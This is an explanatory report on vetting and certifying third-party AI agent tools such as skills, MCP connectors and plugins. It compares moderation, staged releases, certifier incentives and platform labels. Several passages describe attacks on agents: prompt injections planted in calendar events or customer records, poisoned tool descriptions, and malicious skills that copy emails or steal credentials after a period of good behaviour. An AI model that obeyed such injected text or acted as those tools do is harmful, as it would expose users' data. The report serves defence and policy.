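ClawHub, which had almost no checks in early 2026, now has a reasonably detailed moderation process. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the owner of a hidden listing can see why ClawHub hid it. If a scanner flagged a version as malicious, the owner can download the results, fix the problem and upload a new version. A developer who has lost their account uses a separate appeal form. ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false alarm, but only administrators can lift a hold on an account or reverse a ban, according to a copy of the moderators' instructions on Tessl. Reversing a ban restores the hidden skills but not the cancelled access tokens, which is sensible because someone may have stolen the tokens.

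The published rules set no deadline for answering an appeal. A small developer whose tool stays frozen for a month could lose most of its users even if the appeal succeeds. A platform should promise a first decision within a few days and give the case to someone who didn't order the freeze. The tool can stay frozen in the meantime if the alleged harm is serious. If the alarm turns out to be false, the tool should return to its old tier immediately, with no mark on its record.

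### One violation or several

In their four-tier system, Jiang and colleagues would demote a skill after a single safety violation. This rule is right for a tool that steals a password, but it works badly for ordinary errors, because a popular tool would lose its tier every day even with an accepted failure rate of 0.5%.

The alternative is to weigh failures against successes. Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* gives an example in which an agent gains 10 points for each success and loses 20 for each failure, so an agent that failed every third call would keep a steady total. A platform could score tools the same way, but it should not let any number of correctly sent emails make up for a stolen one.

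A workable rule is for the platform to remove a tool after one confirmed theft or one deliberate attempt to get around the sandbox, but to demote it for honest mistakes only when their rate is clearly higher than the one the platform accepted. For the tool above, ten or more mistakes in 1,000 calls would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so a limit of ten would occasionally demote a tool that hadn't got worse. That is tolerable if demotion only brings back approval prompts.

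A strict rule is also easier to abuse. If a marketplace hides any tool that four users report, a competitor with four accounts could take a rival's tool offline on the day of a product launch. Reports should therefore open a review but not change the tool's tier by themselves, unless they include evidence that a reviewer can reproduce. Waiting for a set number of reports can also delay the response to a real theft, because the first victim may be the only person who has noticed it.

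OpenClaw warns that people who abuse reports can lose their accounts, and it doesn't let weaker signals trigger automatic enforcement. For copyright complaints, it asks for a name, an organisation, a contact address and an explanation (*Content Rights Requests*), and staff review each request by hand. These measures discourage false complaints, but a determined competitor can still invent an organisation.

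Planted evidence is harder to deal with than false reports. A competitor could send a legitimate calendar tool an event containing a prompt injection, and the log would then show an attack arriving through that tool. Before blaming the developer, investigators need to establish whether the harmful text came from the tool or only passed through it.

### Releasing updates in stages

A staged release sends an update to a few users first. Suppose a tool has 50,000 users and it takes two days to discover that an update is harmful. Releasing the update to everyone at once would expose all 50,000, while releasing it to only 1% for the first three days would expose 500.

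How well this works depends almost entirely on how quickly someone finds the harm:

| Harm found after | Everyone at once | 1% for three days, then everyone | 1% for three days, 10% until day ten, then everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 50,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 9 days (as with Postmark) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 21 days (as with the Paperclip skills) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

An attacker who knows the schedule can wait. If a harmful update does nothing for four days, the first 500 users see nothing wrong and the platform sends it to the other 49,500. The Paperclip skills stayed clean for six days after their first installs, so a three-day trial for new tools would have ended before they became harmful. Staging each later change would have started a new trial on 11 July, but discovery then took another three weeks. The people behind the badged browser extensions waited for years.

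A small first group can also miss a targeted attack. If the update harms one user in 1,000, a random group of 500 has about a 39% chance of including an affected user, and someone still has to notice the harm. The platform should therefore watch the first group's logs closely instead of waiting for complaints.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Under the same schedule, 49,500 users would keep the flawed version for three days after the fix revealed the flaw to attackers. The fast route for urgent fixes should require a reviewer to confirm that the update repairs the flaw and requests no new permissions. The platform can't rely on the developer's word, because attackers would label their own updates urgent. For a severe flaw, the platform can also switch off the affected function until users have the fix.

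Staging is still worthwhile because it adds little burden to routine updates and limits the damage from accidents and clumsy attacks, though it protects much less against a patient attacker.

### What an operator should measure

Time to detection runs from the release of the harmful version to the first confirmed alarm. In the Paperclip case it was 21 days, while removing the listings took at most 12 hours after the report. Instant removal would have shortened the time the harmful skills spent on the marketplace by only about 2%, so earlier detection would have helped far more. Average time to detection can mislead because it covers only the tools that someone caught. Zenity reports that another malicious skill passed 250,000 installs while going unnoticed for several months. Any average calculated before its discovery would have left it out.

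Platforms should report both how long it took to remove a tool from the listing and how long it took to remove it from users' machines. They prefer to quote the first figure because it is short and they control it, but users remain at risk until the tool is off their machines.

The most useful measure may be the number of installations still active after revocation, which nobody has published for any of the three cases. If 95% of 50,000 clients stop running a revoked tool within a day, 2,500 are still running it. Clients that haven't reported should count as unknown, since a machine offline today may start the tool again next week.

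An operator can test how quickly clients stop using a revoked tool before a real attack happens. It publishes a harmless test tool to volunteers, revokes it without warning, and counts how many clients stop using it within an hour and within a day. Microsoft rehearses its off switches so that staff don't use them for the first time during an incident.

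## Choosing who certifies, who pays and who answers for failure

Someone has to run the tests, sign the approval and decide when to withdraw it. There are four realistic candidates:

| Certifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Packages, test runs and logs from many users | Strong on its own system | Gains from a large catalogue and may sell rival tools | Low per tool, since software does most checks | Its terms usually exclude liability |
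| Paid laboratory | What the developer hands over, sometimes including private code | Strong on security testing | The developer chooses and pays it | High | Its contract is with the developer, not the user |
| Industry body | What applicants submit | Varies | Depends on members' fees, but less on any one developer | Moderate, often with a queue | It usually disclaims liability |
| Deploying company | Local code and its own logs | Knows its own data, but may have no security staff | High, unless it reviews its own tools | Every company repeats the work | It bears the loss |

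The platform owner is the sensible choice to certify most tools, because it can also switch a tool off for everyone. The deploying company has the best incentive to check tools carefully but often lacks the staff. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises companies to read every file in a skill, run its scripts in a sandbox and stop authors from reviewing their own work. A five-person firm is unlikely to do that for each skill it installs.

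### When a bought seal marks the worse sites

The usual objection to a paid certifier is that it earns money by approving applicants. Some of the best evidence comes from privacy seals for websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without seals, using automated tests by the security company SiteAdvisor. For example, SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

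| Seal | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites, 0.38% of which had it, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy ones.

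Payment alone can't explain this, because both organisations charged fees that could reach $7,000 a year or more. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe had also handled 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any site to change anything.

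The evidence that sites with BBBOnLine's seal were safer than sites without it is weak, because it rests on finding three bad sites where about seven would be expected, which could easily be chance. Edelman writes that the result also holds among more complex sites, but the estimate in the table for those sites is negative, so either the sign is a misprint or the advantage disappeared. Strictness also limited the programme's growth. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

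TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman's result depends on using SiteAdvisor's verdicts to measure trustworthiness, but those verdicts covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The comparison shows which sites obtained seals, but it does not show that a seal made any site behave worse.

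The finding applies most directly to optional badges that developers buy after filling in a form. If a tool needs certification to send email, honest developers will apply too, which should raise the share of honest applicants. A platform can check this by comparing the share of certified and uncertified tools that later turn out to be harmful. The comparison should be between tools with similar permissions, because certified tools may have more access that can be abused.

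### What honest newcomers pay

A certifier can be strict with newcomers, but this penalises honest ones for the behaviour of others. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some of this penalty is unavoidable when people can change identity for free.

In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but a cheater can return under a new name and look like any other newcomer.

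Veterans therefore have to do better than newcomers, or cheating and starting again would pay. If a share α of players leaves each round and new players replace them, the best stable average is

1 − α/(2 − α) points per round.

With fixed names, the average payoff would be almost 1. If 10% of players leave each round, free names reduce it to 0.947, a loss of about 5%. If 20% leave, the loss is 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

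They also argue that starting newcomers with low stakes wastes more than making them transfer something to veterans. A sandbox tier is a low-stakes start. An honest developer loses sales and users lose a useful tool, and no one else gains what they lose. But the sandbox also reduces the damage a bad newcomer can do, a benefit the model leaves out.

An entry fee could replace the probation, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may also exclude honest entrants with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identity that each person can obtain only once. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and certifies one pseudonym for them, using cryptography that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. A marketplace could use this to ban a developer permanently without publishing their name, as long as people can't buy or steal identities.

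Two of the model's assumptions fit AI tools badly. In the model, everyone sees every act of cheating, but postmark-mcp copied emails for days before anyone noticed. A cheater in the model also gains only one extra point, about what a player earns from an honest round, but stealing passwords from thousands of users can be worth far more than the thief would lose during any probation.

### When patience pays for an attacker

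Suppose an attacker publishes a useful tool, behaves well for n months to earn promotion, and then steals something worth G. Each month of good behaviour costs c. The platform stops the theft with probability p, and the attacker forfeits a deposit B either way. The expected profit is

(1 − p)G − nc − B.

If p = 0.6, n = 12, c = $500 and B = $2,000, the attacker spends $6,000 on good behaviour and loses the $2,000 deposit. The attack is therefore profitable when 0.4G exceeds $8,000, or G exceeds $20,000. If the platform kept the deposit only when it caught the attacker, the threshold would fall to $18,000. All figures in this example are illustrative.

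The platform can raise the threshold to about $35,000 in any of three ways. The table assumes that probation costs an honest developer $500 a month in lost sales and that money tied up in a deposit costs 10% a year.

| Policy | The attack pays above | Cost to each honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $20,000 | $6,200 |
| 24 months of probation | $35,000 | $12,400 |
| $8,000 deposit | $35,000 | $6,800 |
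| Detection raised to 77% | About $35,000 | $6,200, plus any extra false alarms |

Doubling the probation would cost 1,000 honest developers $6.2 million in total, while the larger deposit would cost them $600,000. But a student who doesn't have $8,000 can't publish. The platform could offer that student a smaller deposit in return for a limit on the number of users. Deposits also need a fair judge, because an honest developer could lose $8,000 over a false alarm.

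Longer probation looks even worse if good behaviour costs an attacker little. An attacker who copies someone else's tool and has an AI agent maintain it might spend $50 a month, which would lower the original threshold to $6,500. The browser extensions that turned malicious in 2024 had behaved well for about six years. At $500 a month, with the same deposit and detection rate, waiting that long would become profitable once the theft was worth $95,000, or 32 cents for each of the extensions' 300,000 users.

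Limiting G is often easier than outlasting the attacker. If each victim is worth $10, the original attack breaks even at 2,000 users, so a cap of 1,000 users would make it unprofitable. None of this deters an attacker who isn't after money, such as a government spying on one company.

### What an expensive evaluation buys

The most developed form of paid certification is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smartcard chips. The developer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to test the product, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026) reports that an evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

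The money does buy real checking. Patel, who used to evaluate products at such a laboratory, describes a developer claiming to support twelve encryption options when testers find only nine. Testers also give a device broken security certificates to see whether it rejects them. A buyer could hardly repeat this work for every product.

The certificate covers one version in one configuration, tested against a list of claims the developer wrote. A developer can leave a popular feature outside the tested boundary. If the product later needs a security patch, the customer may have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing the patch. The search for weaknesses often assumes an attacker with only basic skills and public knowledge. Patel worked at one laboratory and gives no failure rates.

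Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, used software to check 5,356 current and archived certificates against public vulnerability records and found at least one vulnerability for 362 products. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the certification date. In a manual check, about 89% of the software's matches were correct, and it probably missed others.

Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (correlation −0.28) but not noticeably fewer (−0.02). This could mean that stricter evaluation prevents the worst flaws, or that makers of different kinds of product seek different levels. The comparison leaves out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the public database.

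This process would be impractical for most AI tools. A developer with 2,000 customers would have to recover $100 from each to cover a $200,000 evaluation, and the next update would need another review. Laboratory evaluation makes more sense for components that many tools share and that change slowly, such as the sandbox or the gateway that holds users' credentials.

### The ROCA flaw

A shared component can also spread a flaw that every evaluator missed. The chip maker Infineon supplied a software library that generated RSA keys, the pairs of secret and public numbers that devices use for encryption and signatures. The keys had a hidden structure that let an attacker work out the secret number from the public one. *ROCA*, by CRoCS, the research group that disclosed it, reports that the flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Some of those devices had passed a Common Criteria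 security evaluation at level 5+, on a scale that runs to 7.

More money probably wouldn't have led evaluators to the flaw. Evaluators at that level do consider skilled attackers, but finding this flaw took new mathematical research, which can't be scheduled as a checklist item.

It was also hard to find out who was affected. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider sent all EU members a warning that named a company that had built Infineon's chip into its own product, but didn't name Infineon. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the affected identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues followed the references from the two products in the warning and found more than a hundred related certificates. Estonia's certificate wasn't among them because its cards used a different certified chip.

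*Chain of trust* (2024) found that over 10% of Common Criteria products rely on about a dozen chips. AI tools similarly share libraries, so a certifier should publish each tool's component list with its certificate.

### What directory terms promise

A developer who lists a tool with Anthropic or OpenAI gets few promises in return:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Listing fee | None, but submitting requires a paid Claude plan | Possible minor charges, and a right to add fees with notice |
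| Duty to monitor tools | None | None |
| Claims arising from a tool | The developer covers Anthropic's losses | The developer covers OpenAI's losses |
| Removal | At any time and for any reason | At any time and for any reason |
| Appeal | Once for each decision on a plugin | Available |

The Anthropic column combines Anthropic's position on fees, rules for submitting connectors, directory terms and plugin guide. The other column follows OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which also cap the amount a developer can recover from OpenAI at $100.

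Users get little more. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that OpenAI doesn't verify third-party apps and that people use them at their own risk. Anthropic's directory policy describes initial and continuing reviews, but Anthropic accepts no obligation to monitor in its terms. The developer's promise to cover claims protects the platform, and only up to what the developer can pay. If a hobbyist's tool leaks a company's customer list, the company will probably bear most of the loss, unless local law gives it a better claim.

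A free directory can reasonably refuse unlimited liability, but a certifier that charges for approval should accept more liability than a free directory does. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligence in their worst mistakes, and notes that they earned a fee for certifying a site but nothing for refusing one. Charging for every review, whatever the result, would at least remove that incentive to approve.

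### Is malware scanning only for Enterprise customers?

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only for companies on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's own pages support part of this:

| How the tool arrives | Automatic security scan |
|---|---|
| Plugin from Anthropic's directory | Yes, every version before it goes live |
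| Third-party skill or plugin uploaded by an Enterprise customer | Yes, if the setting is on, with some exceptions |
| The same upload on another plan | No |
| Skill uploaded through the programming interface | No |
| MCP server a company adds itself | No |

Anthropic's plugin guide doesn't limit the directory scan to particular plans, so the scan appears to protect everyone who installs from the directory. The report is right about files that companies upload themselves, because Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* limits scanning of those files to Enterprise plans. Some Enterprise customers don't get it either, including organisations that hold their own encryption keys, have Anthropic keep no data, or use its settings for US health privacy law. These customers often have the most sensitive data.

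Novaknown notes that Microsoft scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for free. The fairer comparison is with Anthropic's directory, which also scans its plugins. But the complaint about small companies is reasonable, because a ten-person firm that downloads a skill from GitHub has nobody to read it, and Novaknown reports that Enterprise plans start at 20 seats. Anthropic already reuses the scan result when someone uploads an identical skill, so scanning popular skills for smaller customers would probably cost it little.

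### Public rules on vetting

The UK government's code of practice for app stores, first published in December 2022, is voluntary. It asks stores to check apps and updates for security, give developers useful reasons for a rejection, and remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is clearly malicious. An AI tool marketplace could adopt all of this. But the deadline starts only once the store has confirmed the problem, so it wouldn't have helped much with the Paperclip skills, which went unnoticed for three weeks.

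The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and places most duties on software manufacturers. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet security requirements and provide updates throughout a stated support period.

Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own products, so the CE mark on an ordinary AI tool will often be based on the developer's own declaration. This resembles TRUSTe's approach, although a false declaration can lead to a large fine. The Act generally requires an outside assessment for container and virtual machine software, with an exception for some open-source products. This applies the expensive checks to the sandbox, where they are most useful.

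The Act won't cover many AI tools. It largely exempts open-source software that nobody sells, which includes many skills, and it doesn't generally cover standalone online services. A remote MCP server may therefore fall outside the Act, depending on whether the server forms part of a product.

### When the certifier also competes

A platform that certifies tools can use safety rules to keep out rivals. OpenAI's December 2025 developer terms banned apps that transfer money through its services. By November 2026, OpenAI's own service terms covered payments through ChatGPT Wallet. A payments company could reasonably ask why it isn't allowed to offer the same service.

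In principle, a platform has good reason to treat its own wallet differently from a rival's, because payments are hard to reverse and it can monitor its own wallet more closely. Anthropic's policy also excludes tools that move money unless the company gives written permission. If a platform had to admit every rival on equal terms, it might have to admit some that it can't supervise.

Anthropic presents its directory as even-handed, with no fast track and no recommended connectors. But on the same page, it allows rare exceptions to the standard terms for strategic partners, which it selects itself. Outsiders can't tell whether those partners also get an easier review.

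A platform can answer the complaint by writing down the safeguards behind each restriction and letting any developer who meets them apply. It should put its own tools through the same tests and publish approval times and rejection rates separately for its tools, its partners' tools and everyone else's. If a rejected tool competes with one of the platform's own, someone outside the company should hear the appeal.

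## Judging the labels that platforms use today

A buyer who can't see a platform's approval times or rejection rates has to judge a tool partly by its label. A "verified" label can mean that someone confirmed the developer's identity, tried each function or audited the developer's servers, and the badge may look much the same in each case.

### Five questions for any label

1. What did someone examine, who did it, and when? A test of whether a tool works is different from a search for malicious behaviour.
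2. Does the label change what the tool may do? If not, it is only advice, and the user has to act on it.
3. Does the approval cover one version? If not, the tool that earned the label may no longer be the one running.
4. What triggers a new review? A good answer names events the platform can detect itself, such as a changed tool description.
5. How fast can the platform withdraw approval, and does that also stop existing copies and connections?

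### Claude's Custom, Community and Verified connectors

A user or company adds a Custom connector by entering its web address, and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. When a developer submits a connector to the directory, Anthropic automatically scans it for policy compliance and lists it as Community by default. According to Anthropic's submission guide, a person also reviews some submissions. For the Verified label, reviewers test whether each tool works.

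Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit". For example, a reviewer can confirm that a notes connector returns the right note, but this test wouldn't reveal whether the developer's server had kept a copy.

Developers can't apply for the Verified label. Anthropic may move a listing to Verified review if its automated system flags the connector as highly useful to Claude users, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it measures usefulness. Choosing connectors by usefulness is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time, but it gives useful connectors priority over risky ones. A recipe connector with a million users might get a closer look than one that a few hundred accountants use to open tax records.

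The label has little effect on permissions. Once connected, a Community connector's tools have the same access as any other connector's. But only a Verified listing can use embedded websites and entry points in an MCP App, which is a connector with its own interactive screens. A listing that uses a different web address for each customer also needs the Verified label before Anthropic will publish it. Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat but never a Custom one, according to Anthropic's comparison of the two.

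The developer's own labels affect safety more directly. According to Anthropic's review checklist, Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking each time, but always asks before running one marked destructive. Reviewers test all of a connector's tools only for the Verified label, so perhaps no person has checked whether a Community connector's "read-only" tool only reads.

Neither label is tied to a particular version of a connector. Anthropic confirms that a developer can add or change tools on the server without resubmitting the connector. A reviewer must approve the tool names shown in the directory, but a new tool can be in use before its name is approved.

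In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" of connectors. The current version drops that phrase but doesn't give a schedule. The Anthropic directory policy promises "ongoing reviews" without saying how often they happen.

Plugins get better protection, because Anthropic distributes the files itself and keeps serving the last published version until a newer one passes its scan.

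Anthropic gives no deadline for acting on a report and doesn't say whether removing a listing disconnects existing users. When a provider changes the address behind a listing, existing connections keep working and appear as Custom, according to Anthropic's directory guide. If removal worked the same way, people already using a harmful connector would stay connected.

### OpenAI's plugin directory

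OpenAI moved its app directory into a plugin directory on 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. A plugin can contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity and prove that they control the server's web domain, which Anthropic's directory does not require them to prove. OpenAI also requires a test account, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. The developer writes these test cases, so passing them is better evidence of competence than of honesty.

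The main difference from Claude's connectors is how OpenAI treats tools after approval. It stores their definitions, including names, descriptions and schemas, and scans the server daily for changes. If a calendar plugin adds a tool for deleting events, users can't use the new tool until it passes automated checks. If the developer rewrites the description of an existing tool, the old description stays in use until the new one passes.

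This blocks new tools and poisoned descriptions that fail the checks, but it doesn't prevent changes to the server's code. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explains that calls still go to the live server, where changes take effect immediately.

Some plugins have an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI selects developers for this programme and reviews their plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says the badge doesn't replace a company's own security, privacy or vendor review.

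For many apps, company administrators can enforce stricter limits by allowing only reading, switching off any actions the developer adds later, and choosing when ChatGPT must ask for approval. The role setting "Disabled" is easy to misread, because OpenAI says that eligible members with that setting can still use a plugin if it contains only skills and the company has enabled it.

### Microsoft's certificates and agent registries

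Developers get Publisher Attestation, Microsoft's least demanding label for apps, by answering questions about their own security practices. Most finish in an hour or less, according to Microsoft's programme overview. The answers are valid for a year.

Microsoft 365 Certification is much more demanding, because it requires an independent audit of an app or agent and the servers that support it. It is the only label discussed here that covers what happens to data after it reaches the developer. An app fails automatically if it asks for more permissions than it needs or if administrators can sign in without a second form of identification. Most apps that use outside servers need a yearly penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Microsoft will pay for the test, within limits, if the developer doesn't already run one.

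The audit still leaves gaps. Microsoft doesn't disclose the pass marks, and auditors normally sample four components from a system with more than 30. If they picked four of 200 servers at random and ten were badly configured, they would miss all ten about 81% of the time. In practice, they choose different types of component and can enlarge the sample if they find discrepancies. Between yearly audits, Microsoft relies on developers to report significant changes.

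Certification gives an app a badge and makes it easier to find, but doesn't by itself widen the app's permissions. Microsoft enforces permissions through separate registries.

The Windows on-device agent registry, which Microsoft still described as a preview in May 2026, lists MCP servers that agents on a computer can use. Servers in a suitable Windows package run in a separate session under their own account, where they can use the internet but can't open the user's files or credentials by default. But Microsoft warns in its containment guide that file permission applies to the whole host app, the program the user works with the servers through. If a user lets a document-search server read files, a weather server in the same app can read them too.

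Servers without a suitable package can't run in this sandbox. They stay out of the registry unless the user chooses to "reduce protections", according to Microsoft's registration guide. A server can therefore get more freedom without passing any further test, because the user lowered the protections.

For companies, Microsoft has a separate agent registry in its Microsoft 365 admin centre, where administrators can approve, block or remove agents. Microsoft explains that an administrator must separately permit each MCP server in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, before an agent can use it. An "Available" status reflects the company's settings and does not indicate the tool's quality. Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) describes features for finding OpenClaw agents on company computers and blocking the common ways they run. These features address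 tools that employees install without using any directory.

### The MCP Registry and ClawHub

The official MCP Registry uses publishers' GitHub accounts or web domains to check that they own the names they publish under. This makes it hard to impersonate a known company, but the registry leaves scanning of server code to others. Its *Moderation Policy* calls the registry's approach "quite permissive" and limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a working server with a careless security flaw could stay listed.

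ClawHub checks every release of a skill or plugin. According to OpenClaw's audit guide, by July 2026 its own scanner, ClawScan, examined each release's instructions, files and declared permissions, along with results from other scanners. "Clean" means only that the checks found no blocking issue. Under the rules OpenClaw announced with its VirusTotal partnership, a suspicious skill stays available with a warning, while a malicious verdict blocks downloads immediately. Neither a clean result nor a warning puts the skill in a sandbox.

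### The labels compared

A blank cell means that no clear published answer turned up.

| Label or registry | What someone examines | Effect on permissions | Covers one version? | What triggers a new review | How fast approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: Custom | Nothing | None | No | Nothing | |
| Claude: Community | Anthropic scans for policy compliance; a person reviews some | Same tool access as any connector | No | Changes to the listing, but not to the tools | |
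| Claude: Verified | Anthropic's reviewers test each tool's function | Allows embedded websites and customer-specific addresses | No | Changes to the listing, but not to the tools | |
| OpenAI: listed plugin | OpenAI checks identity, domain, tools and skills | New tools stay unavailable until they pass | Tool definitions and skill files, but not server code | Changed definitions, found by daily scans; new plugin files | Without notice; Codex's directory can take 6 hours to update |
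| OpenAI Verified | OpenAI reviews quality, reliability and usefulness | | | | |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | Independent analysts audit the app and its servers | None by itself | No | Yearly renewal; significant changes the developer reports | At expiry, if the developer doesn't renew |
| Windows agent registry (preview) | Package format and manifest | Suitable packages run in a sandbox | | | |
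| Microsoft 365 agent registry | The company's administrator reviews permissions | The administrator can block an agent | | | Users can't use a deleted agent, though it may stay visible for 24 hours |
| MCP Registry | The registry checks who owns the name | None | No | | |
| ClawHub | Automatic scanners examine the files and instructions | A malicious verdict blocks downloads | Yes | Every release | At once for new downloads |

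Few of these platforms say how quickly they act on a report. Only ClawHub ties its verdict to a complete release, and even that verdict doesn't cover content that a skill fetches later.

### Advice or enforcement

Claude's labels are mostly advice, as are the OpenAI Verified badge and Microsoft's certificate. They help people choose a tool, but they don't limit what it does afterwards. The MCP Registry offers even less, because a listing confirms only who owns the name.

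Software enforces a few of the other decisions. OpenAI withholds new tools until they pass its checks, Windows confines packaged servers, and a company's administrator can block an agent for everyone. ClawHub also blocks malicious downloads, but its "suspicious" warning is only advice.

Microsoft has the most complete set of parts for a path from sandbox to certified status: a sandbox, administrator approval and a serious audit. But it doesn't describe a way for a server to start in the Windows sandbox and earn wider access by passing the audit. Microsoft developed these schemes for different products, and a company would have to connect them itself.

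OpenAI comes closer to a working path for tools to gain trust within one product. A tool starts unavailable, passes checks and then goes through daily scans. An administrator can first give it read access and later add write access. The administrator has to decide what evidence justifies write access, because OpenAI's directory doesn't promote a tool for months of good behaviour. None of the schemes has the full ladder described earlier.

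### The case for light labels

Light labels let small developers reach users quickly. A connector can join Claude's directory after an automatic scan, while Microsoft 365 Certification allows up to 14 days for the first documents, 60 for the main review and another 60 if the developer gets an extension, for a total of 134 days. A student who has built a connector for a local library's catalogue is unlikely to go through such a long process.

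Openness also limits the power of any one company. If Anthropic rejects a connector, its developer can still offer it as a Custom connector, and the MCP Registry will list servers that no commercial directory accepts. A stricter system would make reviewers' mistakes and biases harder to work around.

For many connectors, the user has already made the important decision, which is to trust the company with their data. Someone who keeps their notes with a company, for example, usually takes on little extra risk by searching them through that company's own connector. A modest label may also be less misleading, since a platform that can't see a remote server's code shouldn't imply that it has checked the code.

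The argument from user choice is weaker when the data belongs to other people. A salesperson who connects a carelessly built tool to customer records exposes customers to a risk they had no say in. Advice also works only if someone reads it. Claude shows a reminder before a user connects to a Community connector, but it may have suggested that connector a moment earlier, which makes the reminder easier to ignore.

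Platforms can keep listing tools openly while controlling access more strictly. Anthropic, for example, could let any developer join the directory but have Claude ask the user before each call to a Community tool until someone has tested whether its "read-only" label is true. This would add prompts, and people approve most prompts, so it would make sense to start with tools that reach business records or private messages and not add prompts for the library catalogue.

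### Admitting a Community connector to customer records

Suppose a company has 20,000 customer records in an online database and uses Claude on a Team plan. A salesperson clicks "Request" for a Community connector that can search and update the records. The Owner, who manages the company's Claude account, has to decide whether to approve it.

The label shows that the connector went through an automatic policy scan, but not that anyone looked for security problems. The Owner should first find out who runs the connector's server. If it is the company that already hosts the database, the records aren't going to a new business. If it is someone else, every record the connector fetches may pass through that developer's servers, so the Owner should ask for a recent independent audit that covers them and refuse the connector if there isn't one. A Microsoft certificate for the developer's Outlook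 add-in wouldn't be enough unless the audit included this connector's servers.

Because the Community label doesn't restrict the tools, the company has to set the limits in the database. Members connect with their own accounts, so the Owner can choose five salespeople and have the database administrator give them read-only accounts for the trial. If each account is limited to that person's 200 customers, the trial exposes at most 1,000 records instead of 20,000. The accounts should also hide payment details and identity numbers, which the sales team doesn't need for a search. The database enforces these limits even if the developer has marked a tool as read-only when it can update records.

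The trial should start with invented customers. Each can have an email address that appears nowhere else, so an unexpected message to that address would suggest a leak. Receiving no messages would prove little, because a thief might keep the data without emailing anyone. The salespeople also shouldn't use the connector in the same session as tools that send email or browse the web, since a customer's message in the database could contain a prompt injection.

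Anthropic's approval isn't tied to a specific version, so the company should save the tools' names, descriptions and labels on the day of approval and compare them with the live ones every week. If a tool called "export all customers" appears, or the connector has a new owner or web address, the company should suspend the connector until the Owner has reviewed the change. The company should also repeat the whole review every six months, because the weekly comparison can't detect changes to the server's code.

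All this takes time, and the company may reasonably decide that the connector isn't worth it. If the salespeople only need to look up phone numbers, a weekly export to a file that Claude can read would give them most of the benefit without a live connection. If they need current records, the read-only connector is a sensible compromise. The company should wait to allow updates until it has tested the update functions on a copy of the database and can restore anything the connector changes by mistake.

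To withdraw approval, the Owner needs to remove the connector from Claude and have the database administrator cancel its access to the records. Removing it only from Claude might leave the developer's server with a working key. The company should practise both steps during the trial, when all the records are invented. Neither step can recover data the server has already copied, so the Owner should get a written promise from the developer about what data it stores and how soon it will delete that data.
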